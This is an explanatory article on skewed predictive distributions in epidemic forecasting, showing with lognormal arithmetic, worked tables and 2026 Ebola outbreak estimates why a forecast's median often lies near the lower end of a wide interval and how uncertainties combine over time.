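# Skewed predictive distributions in epidemic forecasting: why the median can lie near the lower bound of a very wide interval, and how to report it

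## What do the median and the 95% interval of an epidemic forecast mean?

An epidemic forecast gives a probability for every possible value of an unknown number, such as how many people will have caught a disease by a given date. Statisticians call this set of probabilities the predictive distribution. Few readers want all of it, so forecasters usually summarize it with a median, which serves as the central figure, and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the outcome with 95% probability. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked every team for a median and eleven intervals around it, at levels from 10% to 98% (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, 2021).

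Suppose a forecast for a new outbreak is for the total number of reported cases three months from now, with a median of 1,000 and a 95% interval from 100 to 10,000.

To many readers this will look like a mistake. They know intervals from opinion polls, where support of 40% comes with a margin of 3 points either way and the best estimate sits exactly in the middle. The middle of the range from 100 to 10,000 is 5,050, and the median is nowhere near it. Its position in the interval is its distance from the lower bound as a share of the whole width:

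position of the median = (median − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound) = (1,000 − 100) / (10,000 − 100) ≈ 0.09

So the median lies 9% of the way up, in the bottom tenth of the interval.

People look for the estimate in the middle of an interval because the usual formula puts it there. According to Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, forecasters in practice calculate most intervals by taking the point forecast (the single best figure) and adding and subtracting the same multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast errors. This symmetric interval is right only if the errors roughly follow the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, which Chatfield tells forecasters to check first. The invented outbreak fails that check, because a symmetric interval around 1,000 cases that reached up to 10,000 would also reach down to minus 8,000.

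### Reading the numbers off simulated outbreaks

Forecasters often get a median and an interval by simulation. They write a model of how the disease spreads, randomly draw values for its unknown parameters from a range consistent with the evidence, and run the model forward to the target date to get one possible outbreak size. They repeat this with new values hundreds or thousands of times and sort the results from smallest to largest.

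A few parameters come up in most such models. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and R0 is its value in a fully susceptible population without control measures. Infections increase while R is above one and decrease while it is below one, according to *Rt*, a handbook page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* (Champredon and Dushoff, 2015) defines the generation interval as the time between a person's infection and the infection of whoever infected them. If Ann catches a virus on Monday and Ben catches it from her on Friday, the interval is four days. The case fatality ratio is the share of cases who die of the infection. Its value depends on who counts as a case, and estimates are usually too high when health authorities find mainly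 severe cases, according to *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015).

For example, in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda for CDC. Each run began with one infected person, who infected a random number of others, who could infect others in turn. The runs differed partly by chance and partly because they used different parameter values. For instance, the average number of people that each patient would infect came from a distribution with a median of 2.87 and half its probability between 2.60 and 3.16, according to CDC's *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*. R0 itself was somewhat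 lower, because the model cancels any infection that would happen after the patient's recovery. The team kept simulating until 500 runs matched what they assumed about the outbreak so far, which in the main analysis was 50 deaths by May 24 and a first death no later than April 24.

Twenty runs are enough to show how the reading-off works. Suppose that twenty simulations of the invented outbreak, once sorted, end with these numbers of cases:

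100, 180, 260, 330, 410, 500, 590, 690, 800, 930, 1,070, 1,250, 1,450, 1,700, 2,000, 2,400, 3,000, 3,900, 5,400, 10,000

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the distribution lies. By a common convention, the i-th of n sorted runs is the (i − 0.5)/n quantile, so the first of twenty runs is the 2.5% quantile and the last is the 97.5% quantile. The range between them, here 100 to 10,000, is the central 95% interval. "Central" means that the interval leaves out equal probability at each end, 2.5% below 100 and 2.5% above 10,000. The median is the 50% quantile, here 1,000, which is halfway between the tenth run (930) and the eleventh (1,070).

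The median depends only on the order of the runs by size. If the largest outbreak had reached 50,000 cases instead of 10,000, the upper bound would have risen sharply, but the median would not have changed. Half the probability lies below the median wherever it sits in the interval. In the invented forecast, 47.5% of the probability falls in the 900 cases between the lower bound and the median. Another 47.5% is spread over the 9,000 cases between the median and the upper bound, so the average density there is a tenth as high. Someone who used the midpoint of the interval, 5,050, as the best estimate would have chosen a number that only two of the twenty runs reach.

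A distribution like this is right-skewed, meaning that it has a longer tail towards high values than towards low ones. (The twenty sizes roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve.) The mean, median and mode coincide on a symmetric bell curve, but they differ in a right-skewed distribution. The mean is the sum of the twenty sizes divided by twenty, which is 1,848. The few largest runs raise it so much that fourteen of the twenty end below it. The mode is the most probable value, where the runs cluster most closely, and here it is around 300. Readers therefore need to know which measure a forecast reports, and the most suitable one depends on what they need the number for. The mean and median also differ in real forecasts. In *Learning from the past*, a paper on forecasting the COVID-19 incidence curve, the mean of the forecast errors lies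 closer to the upper end of the interval than the median does.

The large runs also dominate a graph drawn on an ordinary scale. nfidd's *Forecasting concepts*, a lesson from a course on outbreak forecasting, fits a model to the first 71 days of an outbreak and runs it forward for 28 more. A fairly small number of runs grow very large and make the forecast look very poor. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the count by the same amount, the first week or so looks quite reasonable.

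The forecaster can also count runs in the sorted list to find a threshold probability, which is the probability that the outcome reaches or exceeds a stated number. Two of the twenty runs reach 5,000 cases, so the threshold probability for 5,000 is 10%. Twenty runs would be far too few in practice, since each end of the 95% interval depends on a single simulated outbreak. With 500 runs, about a dozen lie beyond each bound, so the bounds vary much less if the forecaster repeats the simulations.

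### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

Outbreak reports may use the same brackets for several kinds of interval. A confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as R0 in a past outbreak. The 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true value if analysts could collect the data many times and recalculate the interval each time. For example, *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), gives an R0 of 1.37 for an earlier Bundibugyo outbreak, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.02.

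A 95% credible interval contains the unknown quantity with a posterior probability of 95%, by the definition in Lancaster University's *Credibility intervals*. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst gets posterior probabilities by starting from prior probabilities and updating them with data. Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), from a modelling group led by Northeastern University, gives an example from the first days after the outbreak was confirmed. The group simulated outbreaks of many sizes, kept those consistent with the two cases that had travelled to Uganda, and estimated a median of 773 infections with a 90% credible interval from 237 to 1,811. The interval describes infections that had already happened, but it is still skewed, with the median about a third of the way from the lower bound to the upper.

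Many ranges can qualify as a 95% credible interval, and according to the Lancaster notes, analysts usually want the narrowest. With a right-skewed distribution, the narrowest range sits lower than the central one, so the reported bounds depend on which is used. They also depend on the level. For the twenty runs above, a central 90% interval would span about 140 to 7,700, which looks much less alarming than 100 to 10,000 although the forecast is identical.

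The invented forecast's 95% interval is a prediction interval, so the model gives a 95% probability that the future value will fall inside it. Chatfield distinguishes prediction intervals from confidence intervals because a future value is still random when the forecast is made. Even someone who knew R0 exactly could not say how many cases there will be in three months, because who infects whom depends partly on chance. A prediction interval should therefore account for both this chance and uncertainty about the parameters. Chatfield warns that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice, because the calculation usually assumes the model is correct, and the model may be wrong or conditions may change.

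Writers use interval labels loosely, so a label does not reliably identify the type of interval. Chatfield cites forecasters who write "confidence interval" for a future value, and *Learning from the past* uses the term for the range between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of its forecasts. It is safer to check whether the interval is for a parameter, a present total or a future count.

### Forecasts and scenario projections

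A set of simulated outbreaks may be a scenario projection rather than a forecast. Runge, Shea and colleagues, in *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, define forecasts as unconditional predictions of what modellers expect to happen. Scenario projections describe what would happen if certain conditions held, usually without giving the probability of those conditions.

CDC's teaching material distinguishes forecasts from scenarios in a similar way. *Scenario models* (2026) treats scenarios as answers to "What if … ?" questions, for example about better or worse vaccine coverage. *Short-term forecasts* reserves the word "forecast" for predictions about the coming days and weeks, while *Overview* assigns horizons of months or years to scenario models. The invented forecast, at three months, has a longer horizon than most of what CDC would call a forecast.

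The 2026 Ebola simulations are scenario projections. Mooring and colleagues ran their model with 20%, 50%, 70% and 95% of patients in isolation. Among runs that started with 50 deaths, 65% reached 20,000 cases within three months when 20% of patients were isolated, and 1% did when 70% were. Neither figure is the probability that the outbreak would reach 20,000 cases, because the team did not estimate how likely each level of isolation was. Someone who believed that 20% and 70% isolation were equally likely, and the only possibilities, could average the two results into a forecast of 33%. Runge and colleagues accept this kind of weighting, provided that the scenarios together represent the full uncertainty about the parameters that matter most, which two levels of isolation would not.

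### What the forecast counts

The invented forecast is for reported cases, which are only a part of all infections. Some infected people never have a test or see a doctor. For the rest, CDC's handbook describes a biological delay before the infection becomes detectable and a further delay before the report reaches the health department. On 13 June 2026 there were 782 laboratory-confirmed cases in the Bundibugyo outbreak, while ECDC cites an estimate of 2,321 to 8,011 for all infections (a 90% credible interval), roughly three to ten times as many. In Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention says that health workers detect and report 30 to 40% of cases. At that rate, 1,000 reported cases would mean about 2,500 to 3,300 actual cases. A forecast of infections and a forecast of reported cases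 can therefore differ severalfold even when both are based on the same view of the epidemic.

Readers also need to know whether a forecast counts new or cumulative cases. If an outbreak has 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 new cases in five successive weeks, the cumulative count is 10, 30, 70, 90 and 100, so it keeps climbing even as the outbreak fades. A forecaster who expected 20 new cases in the third week instead of 40 is off by 20 for that week, and also for the cumulative count in every later week unless an opposite error cancels it. Bracher and colleagues note that errors in cumulative forecasts build up over time in this way. The invented figures of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are cumulative.

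## Why does multiplying uncertain quantities put the median near the lower bound?

Epidemiologists often estimate case counts by multiplying or dividing other numbers, such as dividing deaths by the case fatality ratio or multiplying reported cases by the number of infections per reported case. Errors in the inputs multiply too, which skews the uncertainty in the result.

Suppose the best estimate for the invented outbreak is 1,000 cases, the product of two uncertain inputs. Each input's true value is equally likely to be a third of its estimate, equal to it, or three times as high. Of the nine equally likely combinations, one gives 111 cases, two give 333, three give 1,000, two give 3,000 and one gives 9,000. The median is 1,000, which is only a tenth of the way from 111 to 9,000. Overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, but the median is closer to the lower bound because dividing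 1,000 by nine removes 889 cases, while multiplying it by nine adds 8,000.

If each error instead added or subtracted 300 cases, the possible totals would be 400, 700, 1,000, 1,300 and 1,600, and the median would be midway between the lowest and highest.

### From products to the lognormal distribution

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(a × b × c) = log a + log b + log c

The base-ten logarithms of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 2, 3 and 4, so the bounds of the invented forecast are equally far from its median on a logarithmic scale.

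By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities is roughly normal, even if the separate quantities are not, as long as the total isn't dominated by a few of them. The logarithm of a product of many independent positive factors is such a sum, so it is roughly normal and the product is roughly lognormal. *Lognormal Distribution*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas, calls this the multiplicative central limit theorem and proves it by taking logs.

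Two numbers fix a lognormal distribution. They are its median, m, and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, σ. Each quantile is m × e^(zσ), where z is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. For the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, z is −1.96 and +1.96. The central 95% interval therefore runs from m/F to m × F, where

F = e^(1.96σ)

In the invented forecast F is 10, which makes σ about 1.17. Putting the two bounds into the formula for the position of the median gives

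position = (m − m/F) / (mF − m/F) = (F − 1) / (F² − 1) = 1 / (1 + F)

The second step multiplies the numerator and denominator by F and divides both by m. The third factors F² − 1 into (F − 1)(F + 1). Since m cancels out, the median's position in the interval depends only on F, the forecast's uncertainty. It is the same for a forecast of 50 cases as for one of 50,000 if both have the same F.

| F | 95% interval around a median of 1,000 | Position of the median |
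|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 667 to 1,500 | 40% |
| 3 | 333 to 3,000 | 25% |
| 10 | 100 to 10,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 to 100,000 | 1% |

When F is close to 1, the median is almost central. For a quantity known to within 10%, F is 1.1 and the median is 48% of the way up the interval, so close to the center that few people would notice the difference on a graph. Plus-or-minus intervals therefore work well enough for precise measurements, including those that come from multiplication.

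The derivation holds for any distribution whose median is the same factor away from both bounds, even if it is not lognormal.

The median's position within the interval also depends on the interval's level. If the invented forecast is exactly lognormal, its central 50% interval runs from about 450 to 2,200, and the median is 31% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound.

### How several uncertainties combine

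The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. In a product, this applies to the logarithms. Since ln F is 1.96 times σ for each lognormal factor, the factors combine as follows:

(ln F)² = (ln F₁)² + (ln F₂)² + (ln F₃)² + …

If three independent inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 3, their product has an F of about 6.7, and its median is 13% of the way up the interval. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.099, and its square is 1.207. Three of these squares add up to 3.62, the square root of 3.62 is 1.90, and e^1.90 is about 6.7. Dividing by an uncertain input, as with the case fatality ratio, adds to the variance in the same way, because division only changes the sign of the logarithm. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out that a desk calculator is enough for such problems, without simulations.

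A common shortcut is to multiply the three upper bounds together and the three lower bounds together. This gives a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in each direction, four times the correct figure. The product has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of reaching 27 times its median, because the combined error in the inputs would have to be far larger than the usual error in any one of them. The resulting range is therefore a 99.93% interval. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes this effect in risk assessment. If an analyst uses a cautious upper estimate for each of several independent inputs, the product is more extreme than any single input estimate, and the difference can be substantial when there are many inputs.

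By the same arithmetic, four independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 3, give an F of 9 and an interval as wide as the invented one, with the median 10% of the way up. That much uncertainty in four inputs would not be unusual early in an outbreak.

Because the formula adds squares, the most uncertain input matters far more than the others. An input with an F of 10 and another with an F of 2 combine to an F of 11, whereas multiplying the extremes would give 20. Learning the second input exactly would narrow the forecast only slightly, from an F of 11 to 10.

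### Correlated inputs

All of this assumes that an error in one input gives no information about errors in the others. If the logarithms of two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the formula for their product gains a third term:

(ln F)² = (ln F₁)² + (ln F₂)² + 2ρ × ln F₁ × ln F₂

Two independent inputs, each with an F of 3, give a combined F of 4.7. With a correlation of 0.5 the combined F rises to 6.7, and with perfect correlation it reaches 9, because both inputs are always too high or too low together. Negative correlation makes the errors partly cancel. At −0.5 the combined F is 3, the same as for one input, and at −1 the uncertainty disappears. If one input is divided by the other, the effects reverse, so positive correlation narrows the result.

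When a forecaster multiplies the current number of infections by future growth, the two quantities are plausibly positively correlated. If an outbreak began on a known date, faster growth since then means more people infected now and probably more new infections per case in the future.

The Ebola outbreak of 2026 gives a likely example of negative correlation. Epiforecasts, a modelling consortium, fitted a single model to reported cases, reported deaths and exported cases. Besides the 2,321 to 8,011 infections mentioned earlier, the model gave a case fatality ratio between 28% and 61%, according to ECDC. Multiplying these two 90% intervals as if the quantities were independent and lognormal gives between about 860 and 3,700 deaths among the people infected so far. This range is probably too wide, because many infections with a low fatality ratio can explain the same reported deaths as fewer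 infections with a high one, so a model fitted to deaths will tend to pair high values of one with low values of the other. Simulated deaths taken directly from the fitted model would preserve this pairing.

Analysts often have no data on how inputs are correlated. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warns that simulation can then give overly optimistic results, while worst-case analysis tends to be far too pessimistic. When the inputs being multiplied are positively correlated, the right answer lies between the result that assumes independence and the result that combines the worst cases of all the inputs.

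### When a product is not lognormal

The distribution of a product of only three or four inputs can look quite different from a lognormal, because the theorem covers only products of many factors. The product tends to be closer to lognormal if each input is already roughly lognormal, since the product of any number of independent lognormal quantities is exactly lognormal.

If one input is much more uncertain than the rest, the product's distribution mostly takes the shape of that input's distribution. Strong dependence, where all the inputs rise and fall together, has a similar effect. The distribution of the sum of their logarithms is then nearly a wider version of the distribution of one logarithm, so adding more inputs does not bring the sum closer to a normal distribution.

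Bounded inputs can skew the logarithms the other way, towards low values. Suppose analysts know nothing about the share of infections that health workers detect, and treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The median is 50% and the central 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 97.5%, so the median is twenty times the lower bound, while the upper bound is less than twice the median. Multiplying by this share stretches the distribution towards low values on a log scale, and dividing by it does the opposite.

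The usual central limit theorem requires the logarithms of the inputs to have a finite variance. If the inputs have such heavy tails that this variance is infinite, the sum of the logarithms may tend towards a Lévy distribution instead of a normal one. *On the generation of log-Lévy distributions and extreme randomness* (Eliazar and Klafter, 2011) studies the resulting products, called log-Lévy. A single extreme factor can determine the size of such a product, so an F calculated from the middle of the distribution is a poor guide to its ends.

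### Estimating the size of the 2026 Ebola outbreak from deaths

By 27 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported 240 deaths in the Bundibugyo outbreak. Only 17 of these had laboratory confirmation and the other 223 were suspected Ebola deaths, according to Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, worked backwards from the deaths to the number of cases. The team came from Imperial College London, the World Health Organization and health institutions in the affected countries. Their calculation is a product of the kind described above:

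cases = deaths × share due to Ebola × growth correction / case fatality ratio

The calculation includes the share because some suspected Ebola deaths will have had other causes. Dividing by the case fatality ratio converts deaths into cases. If a third of patients die, each death stands for three cases.

The growth correction allows for the delay between falling ill and dying, which averaged 11.37 days in an earlier Bundibugyo outbreak. While an epidemic grows, a large share of its cases are recent, and many of the patients who will die are still alive. If cases double every ten days and every death comes exactly 11.37 days after symptoms begin, there are 2.2 times as many cases now as when the people now dying fell ill. In reality the delay varies, and because so many cases are recent, early deaths are overrepresented in the count so far, which makes the correction slightly smaller.

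In their update of 20 May, McCabe and colleagues give the correction as

(1 + r/β)^α

where r is the daily growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time. The values α = 4.42 and β = 0.388 per day describe a gamma distribution (a right-skewed distribution for positive quantities) for the delay, with the mean above and a standard deviation of 5.41 days. With a doubling time of ten days, r is 0.0693 and the correction is 2.07.

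The main estimate for 27 May assumes that 30% of the reported deaths were due to Ebola and that the case fatality ratio was 33%. The calculation is then short:

- 240 deaths × 0.30 = 72 deaths due to Ebola
- 72 / 0.33 = 218 cases, before allowing for growth
- 218 × 2.07 = 451 cases

The 95% confidence interval for this published figure, 396 to 511, covers only chance variation in the number of deaths and treats the other inputs as known. The estimate is therefore almost exactly in the middle of the interval.

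Varying the case fatality ratio already produces some skew. The team used 26% and 40% as alternatives, each seven percentage points from 33%. The lower ratio raises the estimate by 122 cases, to 573, while the higher one reduces it by only 79, to 372. Equal changes in the ratio have unequal effects because the calculation divides by it.

McCabe and colleagues report a range of 306 to 2,521 cases for the method as a whole. The lower end combines all the extremes that lower the estimate (a 30% share, a 40% case fatality ratio and a doubling time of 14 days), and the upper end combines all those that raise it (a 100% share, a 26% ratio and a doubling time of 7 days). They present this as a range across scenarios and attach no probability to it. Scientific American's *Just how big is the new Ebola outbreak?* reported the two ends without the main estimate of 451. A reader who took the midpoint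 would have got about 1,400 cases, three times that estimate.

### The same inputs as a probability distribution

To illustrate, we can treat the three input ranges as independent 95% intervals, symmetric on a log scale. The central value of each range is then the square root of the product of its bounds, and the bounds are that value divided by and multiplied by some factor F.

| Input | Range | F | Share of the log variance |
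|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths due to Ebola | 30% to 100% | 1.83 | 78% |
| Growth correction (doubling time of 14 to 7 days) | 1.70 to 2.73 | 1.27 | 12% |
| Case fatality ratio | 26% to 40% | 1.24 | 10% |

The central values give about 880 cases. Adding the squared logarithms gives a combined F of 1.98, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 440 to 1,740. Under the same assumptions, the published range of 306 to 2,521 would have about a 99.8% probability of containing the true number. It would be a 95% interval only if the three inputs always moved together, with a high share of Ebola deaths accompanying fast growth and a low fatality ratio.

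The interval from 440 to 1,740 illustrates the method and should not replace the published range. Only the fatality ratio came with a 95% interval. The doubling times were loosely based on early genomic analyses, and the range for the share was an assumption. A lognormal share also has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 100%, which is impossible for a true share, although unreported Ebola deaths could have a similar effect on the total. The interval also omits other uncertainties. McCabe and colleagues warn in the 20 May update that their calculation leaves out superspreading (a few patients infecting many others) and uncertainty in the delay to death, and therefore understates the uncertainty. The stacked range may well be a reasonable guide to what was possible, even though stacking is the wrong way to get a 95% interval.

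The share of deaths due to Ebola was the input most worth learning more about. Knowing it exactly would have reduced F from 1.98 to 1.38, whereas knowing the exact case fatality ratio would have reduced it only to 1.91. Chance variation in the death count matters even less, since including it raises F from 1.98 to 2.00. The only interval published around the main estimate reflects this chance variation, the least important of the four uncertainties.

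The team's main estimate also depended heavily on the share of suspected deaths they attributed to Ebola. On 20 May they counted all 131 suspected deaths as Ebola deaths and estimated 678 cases in their main scenario. A week later the death count had nearly doubled and they assumed faster growth, yet the main estimate fell to 451 because they now attributed only 30% of the deaths to Ebola. If they had still attributed all of them, the estimate would have been about 1,500.

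### Checking the median on a log scale

Readers can test whether multiplication accounts for a low median by comparing two ratios. They divide the median by the lower bound, and the upper bound by the median. If the results are about equal, the median is central on a log scale, and multiplication alone can explain its position. In the invented forecast both ratios are 10. The exact position on the log scale is

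log position = ln(median / lower bound) / ln(upper bound / lower bound)

which is 50% for the invented forecast, compared with 9% on the ordinary scale.

If the median is still low on a log scale, something other than multiplication is lowering it. The main Imperial estimate is an example, although it is a scenario result rather than the median of a probability distribution. It is 1.5 times the lower end of the range from 306 to 2,521, while the upper end is 5.6 times the estimate. It lies 7% of the way up the range on the ordinary scale and only 18% on the log scale. It is this low because it combines middle values for the fatality ratio and the doubling time with the lowest value considered for the share of deaths due to Ebola. With a share of 55%, close to the middle of its range on a log scale, the estimate would be about 830 and would lie 47% of the way up the range on the log scale.

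A low median in a forecast may mean that the outbreak has a good chance of dying out early in the model, or that the total can't be lower than the number of cases already counted. Multiplication alone can't explain a lower bound of zero, because a product of positive factors is never zero.

The median can also lie above the middle of the interval on a log scale. McCabe and colleagues made a second estimate from the three cases that Uganda had detected among people arriving from the affected area. They divided these by the probability that a case would travel to Uganda and be detected there, and got a mean of 945 cases with a 95% confidence interval from 196 to 2,274. The mean is 36% of the way up the interval on the ordinary scale but 64% on the log scale. It is this high partly because it is a mean rather than a median. A gamma distribution with nearly the same mean and bounds has a median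 of about 840, which is still 59% of the way up on the log scale.

Here one uncertain input determines the shape of the distribution, because the interval reflects only the chance involved in observing three exported cases. The uncertainty from such a small count has a longer tail towards low values on a log scale. Epistorm's estimate from two exported cases follows the same pattern, with its median of 773 lying 58% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound on that scale. Both estimates are right-skewed on the ordinary scale, but less so than a lognormal distribution with the same bounds.

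A median midway between the bounds on a log scale does not prove that the distribution is lognormal, because three quantiles do not determine how probability is spread between them or beyond the bounds. It also does not identify which inputs caused the spread. An uncertain growth rate can produce the same symmetry even when the current number of cases is known exactly, because each day of growth multiplies the count again.

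## Why does the skew grow as the forecast looks further ahead?

An error in the growth rate enters a forecast again with every extra day. If an outbreak has N₀ cases now and grows at a constant rate of r per day, then after T days

cases = N₀ × e^(rT)

Suppose the forecaster knows N₀ but not r, and describes the uncertainty about r with a normal distribution that has mean μ and standard deviation s. Then rT is also normal, with standard deviation sT, so the number of cases is lognormal:

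- median = N₀ × e^(μT)
- mean = N₀ × e^(μT + s²T²/2)
- F = e^(1.96sT)

Doubling the horizon T squares F, so the median's position in the interval, 1/(1 + F), falls towards zero (the lower bound) as T increases. The mean is e^(s²T²/2) times the median, and doubling T raises that ratio to the fourth power.

The invented forecast could have come from this formula. Suppose there are 100 cases today and the best estimate of the growth rate is 2.56% a day, which doubles the count every 27 days. The 95% interval for the rate runs from zero to 5.12%, which doubles the count every 13.5 days. This interval is symmetric around the best estimate, but the forecast of cases becomes more skewed every month.

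| Days ahead | Median | 95% interval | Position of the median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 215 | 100 to 464 | 32% | 233 |
| 60 | 464 | 100 to 2,150 | 18% | 631 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 9% | 1,990 |
| 120 | 2,150 | 100 to 46,400 | 4% | 7,350 |
| 180 | 10,000 | 100 to 1,000,000 | 1% | 158,000 |

By day 180 the mean is sixteen times the median, and the outcome has only a 12% chance of exceeding it. (The formula needs a correction at the low end, because 2.5% of the growth rates are negative and a cumulative count cannot fall.)

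Uncertainty about today's count matters less as the horizon lengthens. If the 100 current cases were uncertain by a factor of 3, that would be the larger source of uncertainty for the first 43 days, but by day 90 it would raise F only from 10 to about 13. *Simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic on the social network of Slovenia* shows a similar pattern in a much more detailed model. Fixing the initial conditions and the contact network reduced the forecast uncertainty only until about day 10, while fixing the transmission parameters reduced it most in an uncontrolled epidemic.

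### Uncertainty in R over several generations

Epidemiologists often have an estimate of R instead of a daily growth rate. If each generation of infections is R times as large as the one before, then N₀ infections now lead to N₀ × Rⁿ infections in the nth generation. For a lognormal R whose upper bound is F_R times its median,

F = (F_R)ⁿ

For example, CDC's lognormal prior for the mean number of people each Ebola patient infects has a median of 2.87 and an interquartile range of 2.60 to 3.16. The upper quartile of a normal distribution is 0.6745 standard deviations above its median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(3.16/2.87)/0.6745, or about 0.143. This gives an F_R of 1.323 and a 95% interval from about 2.2 to 3.8, with the median 43% of the way from the lower bound to the upper.

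With 15 days per generation, 90 days is six generations. F is then 1.323⁶, or about 5.4, and the median lies 16% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound. One infection today would lead to a median of 560 infections in the sixth generation alone, with an interval from about 100 to 3,000. After twelve generations, or 180 days, F is about 29 and the median lies only 3% of the way up the interval. R0 is about 87% of CDC's mean, but using R0 instead of that mean would multiply the median and both bounds by the same number and leave F unchanged.

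This calculation varies only one parameter, whereas CDC's projection also includes chance, isolation of patients and uncertainty in several other inputs. One of those inputs is the generation interval, which determines how many generations fit into 90 days. Its average ranges from about 10.5 to 20 days under CDC's assumptions, giving 8.6 generations at the short end and 4.5 at the long end. With an R of 2.5, infections per generation would grow about 2,600-fold in the first case and 59-fold in the second.

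R was more uncertain in estimates from the outbreak itself than in CDC's prior. ECDC cites the Epiforecasts estimate of R0, which has a 90% credible interval of 1.29 to 3.06. Over six generations, infections would grow 4.6-fold at the lower bound and 821-fold at the upper bound, a ratio of about 178. For the 90% interval of CDC's prior, the ratio is 17. If the wider distribution is lognormal, its median R is about 2, and the median forecast is 7% of the way from the lower bound of the 90% forecast interval to the upper bound.

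### Why R and current size cannot be combined as if independent

Multiplying this range of growth by the range for current infections would ignore the fact that the two estimates are correlated because they come from the same data.

In the estimates McCabe and colleagues published on 20 May 2026, faster assumed growth meant a larger correction for recent cases, and so a higher estimate of the outbreak's current size. With a case fatality ratio of 33%, they estimated 575 cases for a doubling time of 21 days, 678 for 14 days and 1,092 for 7 days. If each outbreak kept growing at its assumed rate for another 28 days, the totals would be about 1,450, 2,710 and 17,500, a twelvefold range. Starting all three projections from 678 cases would give only a sixfold range, because it would ignore the link between faster growth and a larger current outbreak.

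Fitting a growth curve to case counts creates a similar link. A steeper curve through the same points tends to end higher and start lower, so errors in the growth rate tend to go in the same direction as errors in the current size and in the opposite direction to errors in the starting size. A larger initial cluster with a lower R can therefore produce much the same hospital admissions, which gave Boudreau and St-Onge (2026) good reason to estimate R and the initial number of infections together when they modelled influenza in California in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*.

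For a given growth rate, R also depends on the length of a generation. In the simple model that *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) uses to explain this, R0 equals 1 plus the product of the growth rate and the infectious period. If an epidemic grows at a rate of 1/28 per day, R0 is 1.5 for an infectious period of 14 days, 2.0 for 28 days and 2.5 for 42 days, but in all three cases the epidemic grows 25-fold in 90 days. A forecaster who used these three values of R0 but assumed 15-day generations for all of them would predict growth ranging from 11-fold to 244-fold. The factor of 178 above is therefore too large to the extent that the uncertainty in R reflects uncertainty about the generation interval.

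Drawing all the quantities from one fitted model also preserves these links. Epiforecasts' *BVDOutbreakSize* (2026) estimates infections, the reproduction number, the growth rate and the doubling time in a single posterior distribution. Forecasters can then project forward from each sampled pair of current size and growth rate.

### Fixed, fluctuating and drifting growth rates

So far we have assumed that the growth rate is unknown but constant. If our estimate of it is too high on the first day of the forecast, it is too high by the same amount every day, so the errors add up in proportion to T.

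Independent daily fluctuations in the growth rate around a known average add much less skew, because days of faster and slower growth partly cancel. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then s√T instead of sT. If the invented outbreak's s of about 0.013 were the size of independent daily fluctuations, F after 90 days would be about 1.3 instead of 10.

A growth rate can also drift. People change their habits, governments change the rules and new variants appear, and the effects last beyond a single day. A simple way to model this is a random walk, in which each day's rate equals the previous day's plus a random step. If the steps have standard deviation τ, the drift adds about τ²T³/3 to the variance of the logarithm:

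variance of ln(cases) ≈ s²T² + τ²T³/3

The drift term is small at first but grows faster. If the steps in the invented outbreak have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points a day, drift raises F at 30 days only from 2.2 to 2.3, but F at 90 days from 10 to 20. More data on past growth would reduce s, but would not show how the rate will change after the forecast date.

*Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* uses a random walk for the transmission rate of Ebola, but treats the share of cases reported at one time as independent of the share reported at another. A week of poor reporting distorts that week's count but does not cause further infections, so its effect does not compound.

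Chance in who infects whom compounds over generations. If luck doubles the first generation from 10 infections to 20, later generations will tend to be twice as large too. *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (2022) derives a formula for the resulting variance when every parameter is known exactly. Uncertainty carried over from the past eventually outweighs the new randomness from individual infections, and in one example a second wave has a lower mean than the first but a higher variance. According to the paper, forecasts that include only parameter uncertainty greatly underestimate the risk of very large epidemics, increasingly so at longer horizons. When R is constant and well above one, though, early luck mostly ends up multiplying later infections by a roughly constant factor, so chance does not keep raising F indefinitely as an unknown growth rate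 does.

Small changes in transmission matter most when R is near one, because they determine whether the epidemic grows or shrinks. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to COVID-19 in Spain and found that they could not tell from a slowdown in new infections when the peak would come, or whether the control measures would be enough to produce one. They report that predictions were reliable for only a short period, after which the possible trajectories spread apart extremely fast.

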